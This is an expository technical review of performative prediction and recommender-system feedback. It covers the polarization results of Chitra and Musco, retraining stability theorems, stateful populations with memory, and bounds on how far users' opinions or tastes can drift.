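*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) adds an operator that adjusts the strength of ties to reduce disagreement between people who interact, for example by showing users more posts from people who think like them. The operator must keep each person's total interaction the same and can change the network as a whole only by a limited amount. After each adjustment, opinions settle again and the operator makes another.

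They ran this model on networks of 556 Reddit users who posted about politics and 548 Twitter users who discussed a 2013 election in Delhi. With the limit at 0.5, polarization, measured as the sum of squared distances from the average opinion, rose about 700-fold on the Reddit network and 60-fold on the Twitter one. Disagreement, which the operator was trying to reduce, also rose on the Reddit network.

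A limit of 0.5 is not especially strict. If all ties are equally strong, it lets the operator delete about a quarter of them and spread their strength thinly over other pairs. The increases are also so large partly because opinions began close together. In this model, expressed opinions can never be more polarized than innate ones. Chitra and Musco estimated the innate opinions only roughly, by running the model backwards from the sentiment of users' posts.

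Their theory explains why a near-consensus can be fragile. Suppose two equally large groups have innate opinions of +1 and −1, and each person has on average c ties to the other group. Expressed opinions then settle at about ±1/(2c + 1), however many ties people have within their own group. With ten ties to the other group, opinions are ±0.05. If the operator replaces nine of each person's ten with ties inside their own group, opinions become ±0.33 and polarization is 49 times as high. For someone who started with 100 ties inside their own group, this changes about 8% of their ties.

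Everyone has moved away from the earlier near-consensus and closer to their innate opinions, because the operator has removed the people who were moderating them. Whether this counts as more or less drift therefore depends on the baseline. Returning towards an anchor limits drift in the models of single users, but it polarizes this population.

Chitra and Musco also found a remedy, which was to give the operator a penalty that favours small changes to many ties over large changes to a few. With this penalty, polarization rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5%, even when the overall limit was loose, so the distribution of the changes mattered far more than the total the limit allowed.

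A limit on what the recommender does to each user does not account for the influence that users pass on to each other. In a network where everyone has nine neighbours, with ties of strength one, a recommender might add δ to one user's opinion in every round. The neighbours hear the altered opinion and pass part of it on. In the long run, the displacements of all users add up to 10δ, and most of this total is among people who received no recommendation. If the recommender pushes everyone by δ in the same direction, each person ends up displaced by 10δ.

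An experiment on a single user would miss this, because neighbours who have hardly moved would hold that user's displacement below 2δ. When the recommender pushes everyone, the neighbours move too, and only innate opinions hold users back. A ceiling of δ/κ would therefore be too low if it used a return rate measured in one person at a time. If innate opinions had no weight, a shared push would move the whole population by δ in each round, with no ceiling on the total drift, and differences between neighbours would never grow.

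Social ties strengthen pushes that neighbours share but weaken pushes in opposite directions. If every user's neighbours receive the opposite push, each user in this network ends up displaced by only about half of δ.

In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) tried to use the dampening effect. In their extension of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, users respond to their friends, to recommended creators and to their own initial opinions, while creators adapt to their audiences. Their recommender offers each user the creators closest to the average opinion of everyone within d steps of that user in the social network. Setting d = 0 gives an ordinary recommender, which offers the creators closest to the user's own opinion.

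Schüepp and colleagues simulated 600 users with about 11 connections each, 50 creators and opinions on two topics. With d = 0, users gathered in distinct clusters around creators, and the clusters sharpened over time. With d = 6, clustering fell, but users received content much further from their own views. At d = 3, clustering dropped sharply while the match between users and content stayed close. When users had about 21 connections instead of 11, they clustered less even with d = 0. Schüepp and colleagues also ran the model on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, though they had to invent the opinions.

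In their theorem, strengthening the influence of friends weakens the influence of recommendations, and vice versa. This follows from the assumption that the two weights add up to one, so it is no evidence that friends would counteract a recommender that pushes everybody the same way. Their simulations measure clustering and satisfaction, but not how far users end up from their initial opinions. A recommender that draws people towards the average of their friends could reduce clustering by moving some of them further from their initial opinions than the ordinary recommender would.

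## Does low sensitivity to the deployed model limit total drift?

In the models of users above, each recommendation acts on a person whom earlier recommendations have already changed. In the basic theory of performative prediction, by contrast, the population is stateless, meaning that it responds only to the current model. Under that assumption, a limit on the sensitivity ε limits total drift, however often the operator retrains. The amount of drift it allows depends on how far the model can move.

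### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved the central theorem, which requires a limit on ε and two properties of the loss function. Both properties concern the slope of the loss, or how quickly it rises or falls as the parameters change.

The loss is β-smooth if moving a data point or the parameters by one unit changes this slope by at most β, so a listener who behaves slightly differently has only a slightly different effect on the model. The loss is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2. It then has a single lowest point, and its slope is at least γ times the distance from that point. A small change in the data hardly moves the lowest point if the loss curves sharply, but can move it a long way if the loss is nearly flat.

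Repeated risk minimization converges to a single performatively stable model from any starting point if ε is less than γ/β. The proof of this theorem compares two models a distance r apart.

1. The populations they produce are at most εr apart, by the definition of sensitivity.
2. The operator retrains on each population. At the best fit for the second population, the average slope of the loss is zero. Because the loss is smooth, the average slope at the same point for the first population is at most βεr.
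3. Because the loss is strongly convex, a slope of at most βεr means that the best fit for the first population is at most βεr/γ away.

One round of retraining therefore turns a gap of r into a gap of at most ρr, where ρ = εβ/γ is the contraction factor. If ρ is below 1, every gap shrinks, so there can't be two stable models, because retraining would leave the gap between them unchanged. Ten rounds remove more than 99.99% of the distance to the stable model when ρ = 0.3, but may remove only about 10% when ρ = 0.99.

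The theorem assumes that the operator sees the whole population. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove a weaker result. If ε is below half the original threshold and the samples are large enough, the model very probably gets close to the stable model and stays close.

Retraining can also converge when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scored 18,357 loan applicants, who responded by adjusting three of their ten recorded features. Their reported values of β and γ put the threshold for ε at about 0.03 at most. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε, of which only 0.01 met the condition, and diverged for large ones.

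### What can happen without the assumptions

To study whether the model settles, Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption. In all three, the data are a single number, y, which depends on the model. The examples also show how far the population moves.

Suppose first that the loss is βyθ, a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and y = εθ. This loss is smooth and convex but not strongly convex. Its lowest point is at one end of the range, so the best fit is −1 when y is positive and 1 when y is negative. The model jumps between the two ends forever, however small ε is, but the population only moves between −ε and ε.

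If the loss is strongly convex but has a sharp kink, small changes in the data can move the best fit a long way. In the example, y is again εθ, and the model alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε). With ε = 0.01, the model alternates between 2 and −50, and the population between 0.02 and −0.5. Making ε smaller doesn't keep the population near its starting point, because the model swings proportionally further and the population still reaches −0.5.

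The last example uses the ordinary squared loss, for which β = γ and so ρ = ε. The population is at y = 1 + εθ, and the best fit predicts exactly that, so each retraining changes the model from θ to 1 + εθ. If ε = 1, both the model and the population move up by one unit in every round, without end. If ε is greater than 1, they normally move away faster and faster. If ε = 0.9, they settle at 10.

Above the threshold, a stable model may still exist but be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that finding one is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. This holds even for a quadratic loss and a population that responds linearly, and, if the operator wants a precise answer, even when ρ is barely above 1. (An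 operator who may choose at random among several models can avoid the difficulty, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves.)

### Two limits on drift

The theorem is about models, but two limits on the drift of the population follow from its ingredients. Let θ₀ be the first model and θₜ the model after t rounds. The definition of sensitivity applies to any two models, including these, so

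W₁(D(θ₀), D(θₜ)) ≤ ε‖θₜ − θ₀‖.

If no two permitted models are more than w apart, the population never drifts further than εw from where it was under the first model. This limit does not depend on the number of rounds. It holds without smoothness or strong convexity, even if the model never converges.

The other limit applies when the theorem's conditions hold. If the first update moves the model by u, the second moves it by at most ρu, the third by at most ρ²u, and so on. These distances add up to at most u/(1 − ρ), so

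W₁(D(θ₀), D(θₜ)) ≤ εu/(1 − ρ).

This limit resembles the ceiling δ/κ for a person who drifts back to an anchor, where the effects of old steps fade, but here the drift is limited because each update is smaller than the last.

Low sensitivity can therefore limit total drift however many updates occur, which a step cap alone cannot do. Under a step cap, drift can grow to Tδ because each step starts where the last one ended. A stateless population responds only to the current model, so its drift does not accumulate. If the model returns to its starting point after ten thousand updates, the population does too.

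But a system can meet the stability condition and still allow a lot of drift. In the example with y = 1 + εθ, if the operator starts from θ = 0, the population starts at 1 and the first update has size 1. With ε = 0.9, the limit on drift is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the population does move by 9, from 1 to 10. With ε = 0.99, it moves by 99, but a regulator who checked only whether retraining would settle would approve both systems.

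Limiting the size of each model update does not bound total drift either. If no update exceeds s, the population moves by at most εs per round, but these movements can add up. In the same example, with ε = 1, updates of size 1 are enough to move the population arbitrarily far. The operator must also restrict the range of permitted models or ensure that later updates shrink.

Both limits measure drift from the population under the first model. That population may already be far from where it would have been without the service, as with the autoplay function that moved every listener by 0.30 under all models. If one of the permitted models has no influence on people, the population under that model can serve as the baseline instead, and the drift from it is at most ε times the distance between that model and the current one.

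### The biased coin

The two groups of listeners in the first example came from a problem that Perdomo and colleagues describe as predicting a biased coin. The true probability that Y = 1, or that a listener plays the song, has the general form

½ + μX + εθX.

Suppose μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, instead of both being 0.2 as in the first example. If the prediction has no effect, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.60 for coins with X = 1, or listeners in the first group. An operator who ignored the effect would choose θ = 0.1, which predicts 0.60. Deploying that model raises the true probability to 0.63, so the operator has to retrain. The stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), or 0.143, and the optimal model is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

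| Model | θ | Predicted probability | True probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.250 |
| Ordinary fit | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

For this loss, ρ equals ε, which is 0.3. Starting from θ = 0, the first update has size 0.1, so the limit on drift is 0.3 × 0.1/0.7, or 0.043. Retraining moves the first group exactly this far, from 0.600 to 0.643. If θ must stay between 0 and ½ to keep predictions between 0 and 1, no permitted model can move the group by more than 0.15.

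As before, the optimal model moves people further because this makes them easier to predict. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of an event with probability p has an average squared loss of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. Raising the probability from 0.643 to 0.675 reduces this unavoidable loss from 0.230 to 0.219. To cause this change, the operator must predict 0.75 when the true probability is 0.675, which adds 0.006 to the loss. The total, 0.225, is still lower than the stable model's loss.

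Ordinary retraining would not find the optimal model, because its loss on data produced by the stable model is 0.241, which is higher than the stable model's own loss. The optimal model becomes better only after its deployment has changed listeners' behaviour. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the operator loses 0.011 on learning and gains 0.016 from steering. Finding such a model could require testing many others on people first.

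The optimum can also lie closer to the starting point than the stable model does. Suppose people resist predictions, so that ε is −0.3. The stable model then lowers the first group's probability from 0.600 to 0.577, while the optimal model lowers it only to 0.581. The operator again gains from more predictable behaviour, which in this case means moving people less.

Low sensitivity also limits how much steering can add. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. The populations these models produce are therefore at most 2Lε²/γ apart. If ε falls from 0.3 to 0.03 in the coin example, the difference between the stable and optimal populations falls from 3.2 percentage points to 0.01.

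With higher sensitivity, steering can cause much more drift than retraining, even when retraining would settle. Suppose ε is 0.6 and θ lies between 0 and ½. Retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where 75% of the first group play the song. But the average loss keeps falling as θ rises to ½, so an operator who steers would choose θ = ½. At that value, the model predicts that everyone in the group will play the song, and 90% do. The probability has risen by 0.30, which is the most that the limit εw allows and twice the rise under retraining alone.

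### Does a small ε mean a small effect?

The value of ε depends on the units of the parameters. If the operator of the coin model writes θ in hundredths, so that 0.25 becomes 25, the distance between any two models becomes a hundred times as large, and the sensitivity of the same populations falls from 0.3 to 0.003. An operator could therefore meet a regulator's requirement that ε be below 0.01 without changing how the system behaves. The drift limits εw and εu/(1 − ρ) don't depend on the units, because the distances between models grow by the same factor as ε shrinks.

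The contraction factor can depend on units too. Perdomo and colleagues use a single β to limit how fast the slope changes with the data and how fast it changes with the parameters. If the coin model's parameter is measured in units a hundred times larger, their formula gives ρ = 30 instead of 0.3, although retraining does the same thing. The version in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner requires smoothness only in the data, and it gives 0.3 with either unit.

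Even that version can change if the operator rescales some parameters and not others. Suppose retraining sets the first parameter to twice the old value of the second, and the second to a tenth of the old value of the first. In the original units, one round can double the distance between two models. If the second parameter is expressed in units 4.5 times smaller, every round more than halves the distance. Retraining settles whichever units are used, but the change in distance over one round is enough to show this only in the rescaled units.

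A more serious problem is that many services act on whether a prediction is above or below a cutoff. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed cutoff. A tiny change in a prediction can then decide whether a student gets help, so the student's response has no finite sensitivity. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites data from Wisconsin public schools in which the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff. A recommender that shows ten songs has a similar cutoff between the tenth- and eleventh-ranked songs.

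In a population, such jumps may average out. Suppose hearing a song moves a listener's taste by 0.01, and the service plays it to everyone whose score is above a cutoff. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the cutoff by 0.1 adds a tenth of the listeners and moves the population by 0.001, which gives a sensitivity of 0.01. If all listeners have the same score, an arbitrarily small change in the cutoff can add all of them at once, so no finite ε is large enough.

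Even then, the population moves by only 0.01. In a stateless population, total drift can't exceed the largest distance between any two populations that the permitted models can produce. That distance can be small even when ε is infinite. Restricting it is a better way to limit drift than restricting ε, although someone would have to measure or estimate it.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that if everyone knows a cutoff rule and responds perfectly, people either move exactly to the cutoff or don't move at all, which leaves a gap just below it. Real data often lack such gaps. Credit scores from 2003 had a continuous distribution even though lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620, and Yelp restaurant ratings showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them. Scores on New York's high school exit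 exams did jump at the pass mark because teachers were adjusting them, but the jumps disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose that people instead respond to slightly inaccurate impressions of the rule, in which case the population's response changes smoothly with the model. This makes a finite ε more plausible when people are reacting to a rule, but not when the jump comes from the operator's own decision, as it did in the schools.

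### Neural networks

Many modern recommenders are neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in the parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, replaced the assumption about sensitivity to parameters with one about sensitivity to predictions. They argue that people respond to a model's predictions, not its parameters, and that none of the major applications justifies the original assumption. The squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't convex in the parameters.

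Their condition for retraining to settle is

√(Cε) M/γ < 1.

Here M is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, γ is its minimum curvature, and C allows for differences between the populations that different models produce. If any mixture of two permitted prediction rules is also permitted, retraining converges to a single set of predictions. Neural networks don't generally meet that requirement. For networks that can closely approximate the best predictions, Mofakhami and colleagues prove that retraining with the squared loss converges to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions if the left-hand side is below ½.

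If predictions are probabilities, two models' average predictions can never differ by more than 1, however the engineers scale the parameters. This also limits drift. If the data record taste on a scale from 0 to 1, an inequality that Mofakhami and colleagues cite implies that the population can't move by more than half the square root of ε. To keep that movement within 0.05, ε would have to be at most 0.01.

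But this ε is a stricter measure than the original one. It uses the χ² divergence, which compares how common each kind of data point is in two populations, while the Wasserstein distance measures how far the points have moved. If every listener moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 but the χ² divergence is infinite, because nobody was at 0.51 before. The assumption therefore excludes some cases of slow, uniform drift. Mofakhami and colleagues couldn't return to the Wasserstein distance, because they found an example in which retraining oscillates forever however small the Wasserstein-based ε is.

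In their main example, a social media service rejects some posts, and users revise them. The example treats each revised post as a fresh draw from the original distribution. The chance of rejection is the model's prediction plus a minimum, m, and predictions range from 0 to 1 − m. The contraction factor is (1 − m)/m, so the guarantee for networks requires m to be above two thirds. When m is 0.9, the service rejects at least 90% of posts, yet each kind of post becomes at most 10% more or less common. The distribution hardly changes because the revised posts resemble the originals as a group, although most users have changed what they wrote.

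Other definitions of sensitivity may make stability easier to guarantee without limiting drift. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, object that the slope of the loss may have no upper limit in complex applications, and that most work in the field relies on linear examples. They define sensitivity by how much a model's prediction errors differ between two populations. In their method, retraining settles if εC is below 1, where C is now a weight the operator chooses. A smaller C gives fitting the data less priority relative to keeping the parameters small. But two populations can be far apart and still produce the same errors, so limiting this kind of sensitivity doesn't limit how far people move.

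Keeping the parameters small can reduce drift, but it makes the model less accurate. If the operator of the coin model with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 adds a penalty of θ² to the loss, retraining settles at θ = 0.059 instead of 0.143. The first group's probability then rises from 0.600 to only 0.618, but the model predicts 0.559. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to guarantee stability may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In this example, strengthening the penalty further would push θ toward zero, and the service would stop influencing the two groups only because it no longer distinguished between them.

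## What changes when the population remembers past recommendations?

The limit εw on total drift applies only to stateless populations, which respond to the current model alone. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) extended the theory to stateful populations, which are also affected by earlier models. Low sensitivity can still limit a stateful population's total drift, but the limit is looser, and the population can keep moving while the model stays the same.

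### The transition map

Brown and colleagues replace the distribution map D(θ) with a transition map, Tr, which also depends on the previous population. If people's data has distribution d before a round and the operator deploys the model θ, the distribution afterwards is Tr(d; θ).

They call a transition map ε-jointly sensitive if, for any two populations d and d′ and any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ εW₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖.

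The term εW₁(d, d′) limits memory. When two different populations are exposed to the same model, at most a share ε of the difference between them remains after one round. The term ε‖θ − θ′‖ limits the response to the model, as sensitivity did before. Because the same ε appears in both terms, it has to be at least as large as the stronger of the two effects.

If ε is below 1 and the operator keeps deploying the same model, every starting population approaches that model's fixed-point distribution. History then affects how long the population takes to get there, but not where it ends up. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of users, ε cannot be below 1, because the same recommendations can drive two similar listeners apart. Under mere exposure, ε can be below 1 but has to be at least 0.99, because two people who each move 1% of the way towards the same item keep 99% of the difference between them.

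Brown and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimization converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. The stateless theorem requires only that εβ/γ is below 1, and the extra ε comes from memory. If two populations are a distance r apart, the models that fit them best are at most βr/γ apart. One round later, memory contributes at most εr to the distance between the populations, and the difference between the models contributes at most εβr/γ. Under the condition, these add up to less than r, so the distance shrinks. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable pair of a model and its fixed-point distribution, where the model is the best fit to that distribution.

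Since β is never smaller than γ, the condition can hold only if ε is below ½, which means that more than half of any difference between two populations must disappear in each round. How much disappears depends partly on the length of a round. A listener who loses a tenth of any remaining displacement each day has 48% of it left after a week. Weekly retraining could therefore meet the condition where daily retraining doesn't, unless the extra days also let each model change people too much.

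### When memory and retraining reinforce each other

Brown and colleagues give an example in which the stricter condition is necessary. The population is a single number y, such as average listening time, and the operator uses the squared loss, so the best fit is simply the latest value of y. The next value is

y(next) = 1 + εy + εθ.

Without the term εy, this is the stateless example, in which the population reached 10 when ε = 0.9. If the operator retrains every round, θ equals the latest y, and the rule becomes y(next) = 1 + 2εy. Then y settles at 1/(1 − 2ε) if ε is below ½ and never settles otherwise. The table compares the long-run value of y in this case with its value in two others.

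| ε | Retraining, no memory | Memory, model frozen at θ = 1 | Retraining and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 5 |
| 0.49 | 1.96 | 2.92 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 4 | no limit |

Memory and retraining each have a moderate effect here on their own. Together they can move the population much further, because each new model fits a population that earlier models have raised, and then raises it again. With ε = 0.49 and a start at 1, y rises by 0.98 in the first round and by less in every later round, but still approaches 50. With ε = 0.5, it rises by 1 in every round. If the unit of y were a thousand times larger, each step would be 0.001, and the total would grow as Tδ.

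With ε = 0.6, retraining takes y from 1 to 32 in ten rounds and to 225 in twenty. Freezing the model at 1 prevents growth on this scale, but y still climbs from 1 to 4, whereas in the stateless theory a population stops moving when the model does. A regulator who limited only model updates would not prevent this fourfold increase.

### How far can a population with memory drift?

Joint sensitivity gives a limit on total drift if the operator restricts the range of models. Suppose every deployed model stays within a distance R of some reference model, and the population starts at the reference model's fixed point. Let x be the population's distance from that fixed point. In each round,

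x(next) ≤ εx + εR.

So x is at most εR after one round, εR + ε²R after two, and so on. These terms never add up to more than

εR/(1 − ε).

If the population starts elsewhere, its initial distance from the fixed point shrinks by at least the factor ε each round, so the same limit applies in the long run. Brown and colleagues prove a closely related result, that the fixed points of two models a distance R apart are at most εR/(1 − ε) apart.

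The limit holds whether or not retraining settles. In the example with ε = 0.6, where unrestricted retraining diverges, if the operator keeps θ between 1 and 1.5, the limit is 0.6 × 0.5/0.4, or 0.75. Starting from y = 4, retraining pushes θ to 1.5 and keeps it there, and y settles at 4.75, a rise of exactly 0.75.

The limit becomes useless as memory approaches permanence. It equals R for ε = 0.5, 9R for ε = 0.9 and 99R for ε = 0.99, and there is no finite limit for ε = 1. Memory also gives the recommender more room to steer the population. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss on its own fixed-point distribution, and prove that it lies within 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) of any stable model. For ε = 0.9, this bound is ten times the corresponding bound in the stateless theory.

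Part of this looseness comes from using one number for two effects. Let κ be the share of any difference between populations that disappears each round, and let σ be the most that the next population can move per unit of change in the model. The same argument then gives a limit of

σR/κ.

This limit is σR/κ, which is the ceiling δ/κ with the step cap δ replaced by σR, the largest push that a permitted model can add in one round. If κ is 0.01, σ is 0.001 and R is 1, the limit is 0.1. With a single ε, which would have to be 0.99, the limit is 99. The refined limit also exactly matches the simulation by Lanzetti and colleagues, in which the population moves two thirds of the way to the recommendation in the long run.

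All these limits apply to drift from the fixed point of a reference model. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) instead uses the average that the population would have had if predictions had no effect. This baseline is closer to what people worry about.

### Slow is not small

A population may respond so slowly that each round's change looks negligible. Brown and colleagues describe a simple case, geometric decay, in which a share κ of the population's distribution updates to match the current model in each round:

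d(next) = (1 − κ)d + κD(θ).

Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* that if the operator keeps the same model, a share (1 − κ)ⁿ of the original distribution is left after n rounds. Suppose κ is 0.01, all listeners start at 0.50 on the scale from acoustic to electronic, and the model would eventually bring them to 0.80.

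| Rounds | Share of the full shift | Average taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.503 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.529 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.690 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.785 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.798 |

No round moves the average by more than 0.003, and a one-round experiment would capture only a hundredth of the eventual effect. Halving κ would halve the first step and double the time the drift takes, but the population would still end up at 0.80. κ cancels out of the limit σR/κ because people who respond slowly also forget slowly. If D has sensitivity ε, then σ = κε and the limit is εR, the same as in a stateless population.

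Slow forgetting also delays recovery. If the operator went back to a model that leaves listeners at 0.50, undoing half of the shift would take 69 rounds, compared with one round in a stateless population.

Different individual movements can produce the same population average. Ray and colleagues suggest that κ might be the share of people who become aware of the model in each round. In that case, a few listeners jump from 0.50 to 0.80 each round and the rest stay where they are. Alternatively, every listener might move 1% of the remaining distance to 0.80 each round. The average and the Wasserstein distance from the start are the same in both cases, and both take the whole population to 0.80. But a step cap of 0.01 would forbid the jumps and permit the gradual movement.

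Retraining can converge even when κ is tiny. The theorem of Brown and colleagues doesn't cover κ = 0.01, because its ε would have to be at least 0.99. But if memory and response are measured separately, one round of retraining multiplies the gap between two populations by at most 1 − κ + κεβ/γ. This factor is below 1 whenever εβ/γ is, as in the stateless theory. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, Li and Wai (2021) proved a similar result for a learner that updates after every data point while people are still adapting, as when loan applicants take months to build up a credit history. If sensitivity is small enough and the update sizes are suitable, the average squared distance to the stable model after k updates falls in proportion to 1/k. In these cases memory slows convergence but doesn't change which model the process converges to.

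### Retraining less often or with a penalty

An operator could let the population catch up before each update. In delayed retraining, which Brown and colleagues also analyse, the operator deploys the same model until the population is close to its fixed point, then fits a new one. Parking prices can follow a similar pattern, since a city may announce new prices only once a quarter and drivers take time to notice and adjust. Ray and colleagues designed algorithms that use this pattern to find the optimal decision instead of the stable one, and tested them in simulations based on a parking experiment in San Francisco.

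Brown and colleagues compared delayed and ordinary retraining on the simulated loan applicants of the stateless theory. They copied the applicants into three groups. One responded to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. They ran 300 rounds at three strengths of response. At the two weaker strengths, delayed retraining settled after fewer updates than ordinary retraining but always took more rounds. Accuracy at these strengths was high long before the models stopped changing.

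Groups that heard about a model late were at a temporary disadvantage. At the middle strength, over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest under ordinary retraining, and 2.09% more under delayed retraining. Brown and colleagues had expected delay to reduce the disparity but found no clear advantage for either method. All three groups started with the same data, so the gap came only from how quickly they learned of the new model.

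Delaying updates does not prevent a runaway. If the operator waited for the population to settle completely before each update, a gap of r between two models would become a gap of at most εβr/(γ(1 − ε)) after the next update. This bound is below r exactly when ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, the same condition as before. In the example with ε = 0.6, the population would settle at 4 under the model θ = 1, at 8.5 after the next update and at 15.25 after the one after that. Anyone who inspected the service just before one of these updates would find that the population had stopped moving.

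A penalty on large predictions works better, at least for stability. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies outcomes that depend partly on the prediction and partly on something the model doesn't affect, such as a video's quality. He proves that a large enough penalty makes retraining settle, however strong the feedback is. His basic model has no memory, but a penalty also works in the example with ε = 0.6. If the operator adds θ² to the loss, the best fit is half the latest outcome, and the rule becomes y(next) = 1 + 0.9y.

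Retraining then settles with y at 10 and the prediction at 5, half the true value. This outcome is stable, but y ends further from its starting value of 1 than it did with the frozen model, where it reached 4. If ε were 1 or more, no penalty could stabilise the example, because memory alone would keep y growing.

### A limit on how many people change

Another local limit restricts the number of people who change in each round, instead of how far each of them moves. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, derive what such a limit implies for the total. They consider a sample in which at most a given share of people change per round. If the data lie on a scale from 0 to 1, the sample's total movement in T rounds, in Wasserstein distance, is at most

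share × (1 + f + f² + … + f^(T−1)).

Here f is ε(1 + L), where L is the most the best-fitting model can move per unit of change in the data. Under the assumptions above, L is at most β/γ, so f < 1 has the same meaning as the stability condition of Brown and colleagues.

If at most 1% of people change per round, T rounds can't move the sample by more than 0.01T, whatever f is. The new bound improves on this limit only when f is below 1, where it stays fixed however many rounds pass. If f is 0.9, for example, the sample never moves by more than 0.1 in total. If f is 1, the new bound is also 0.01T, which covers the whole scale after 100 rounds. If f is 1.1, the new bound is looser and covers the whole scale after 26 rounds.

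Rodemann and colleagues also bound how much worse a model may do on the wider population than on the sample it was trained on. In their example from German employment records, at least one recorded feature changed within 14 days for 1,816 (3%) of the 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. With 95% confidence, the loss of a model that predicts long unemployment would then be at most 0.3 higher on the population than on the sample, with 0.29 of that due to the changes in people's data. A forecast of 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69. The records contain no past predictions, so we can't tell how many of the 1,816 changed because of a prediction. When the operator keeps retraining on the whole population, the bound on the summed excess loss rises by the same amount every round, but it limits only the operator's errors and not how far people move.

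A population can also drift without anyone changing. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies a special case of the stateful framework in which each group's makeup stays fixed, but its share of the population depends on the model's accuracy for that group. If a music service predicted acoustic fans' tastes badly and they left, the average taste of its users would become more electronic, even with a step cap of zero.

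### Can an operator measure the memory?

All the limits above depend on the transition map. Brown and colleagues caution that nobody has a clear way to verify in practice that a fixed transition map exists, let alone determine how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional claims that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world doesn't respond too strongly to its history or to the operator's choices. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that recorded even a stateless distribution map from real deployments, and they warn that doing so could be very expensive or unethical. A transition map would be harder to record, because the response to each model also depends on the state of the population when the model is deployed.

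Routine retraining can hide memory completely. For example, a population without memory might follow y(next) = 1 + 0.8θ, and one with memory might follow y(next) = 1 + 0.4y + 0.4θ. If the operator retrains every round, θ equals the latest y, so both populations follow y(next) = 1 + 0.8y and produce identical data in every round. Their data differ only if the operator does something else, such as freezing θ at 1. The population without memory then stays at 1.8, while the one with memory climbs to 2.33.

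Hardt shows that, when the response is constant and depends only on the current model, two successive updates are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. In this example, the calculation would give 0.8 for both populations, although the population with memory has an immediate response of only 0.4. Hardt also shows that the method fails when the response changes over time, because the updates then reflect those changes too. Real populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as Lee and Zrnic (2026) stress in *Partially Performative Prediction*.

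*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) proposes a way to separate memory from immediate response. The operator makes small random changes to each model, so that the model and the previous population no longer change together, and then estimates both effects from a series of past deployments. In one dimension, the long-run response is the immediate response divided by one minus the memory, which is σ/κ in the notation above. The operator can therefore estimate a population's long-run state without waiting for the population to reach it. The method assumes that the population's distribution has a known mathematical form with only a few unknown parameters, and that the population would settle under any fixed model.

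Even under these assumptions, a small error in measuring memory can greatly change the predicted drift when memory is long. If the immediate response is 0.001 and the population keeps 99% of a displacement each round, the long-run response is 0.1. If it keeps 99.5%, the long-run response is 0.2, which doubles the predicted drift.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves a stability guarantee that doesn't require a transition map. If the operator uses a no-regret algorithm, the sequence of models is stable in the sense that its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight, judged on the data that arose. This holds however people respond and however long they remember. But because the comparison takes those data as given, the guarantee also holds for a population that never settles, and it doesn't limit how far that population moves.

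## Does a stable feedback loop mean a population that has not moved far?

Once a model is performatively stable, the operator has no reason to retrain, because fitting a new model to the current data returns the one already in use. Stability doesn't guarantee anything else, including that the population has stayed close to where it started. The definition compares models on the data that the deployed model produces, and it doesn't compare that data with a baseline.

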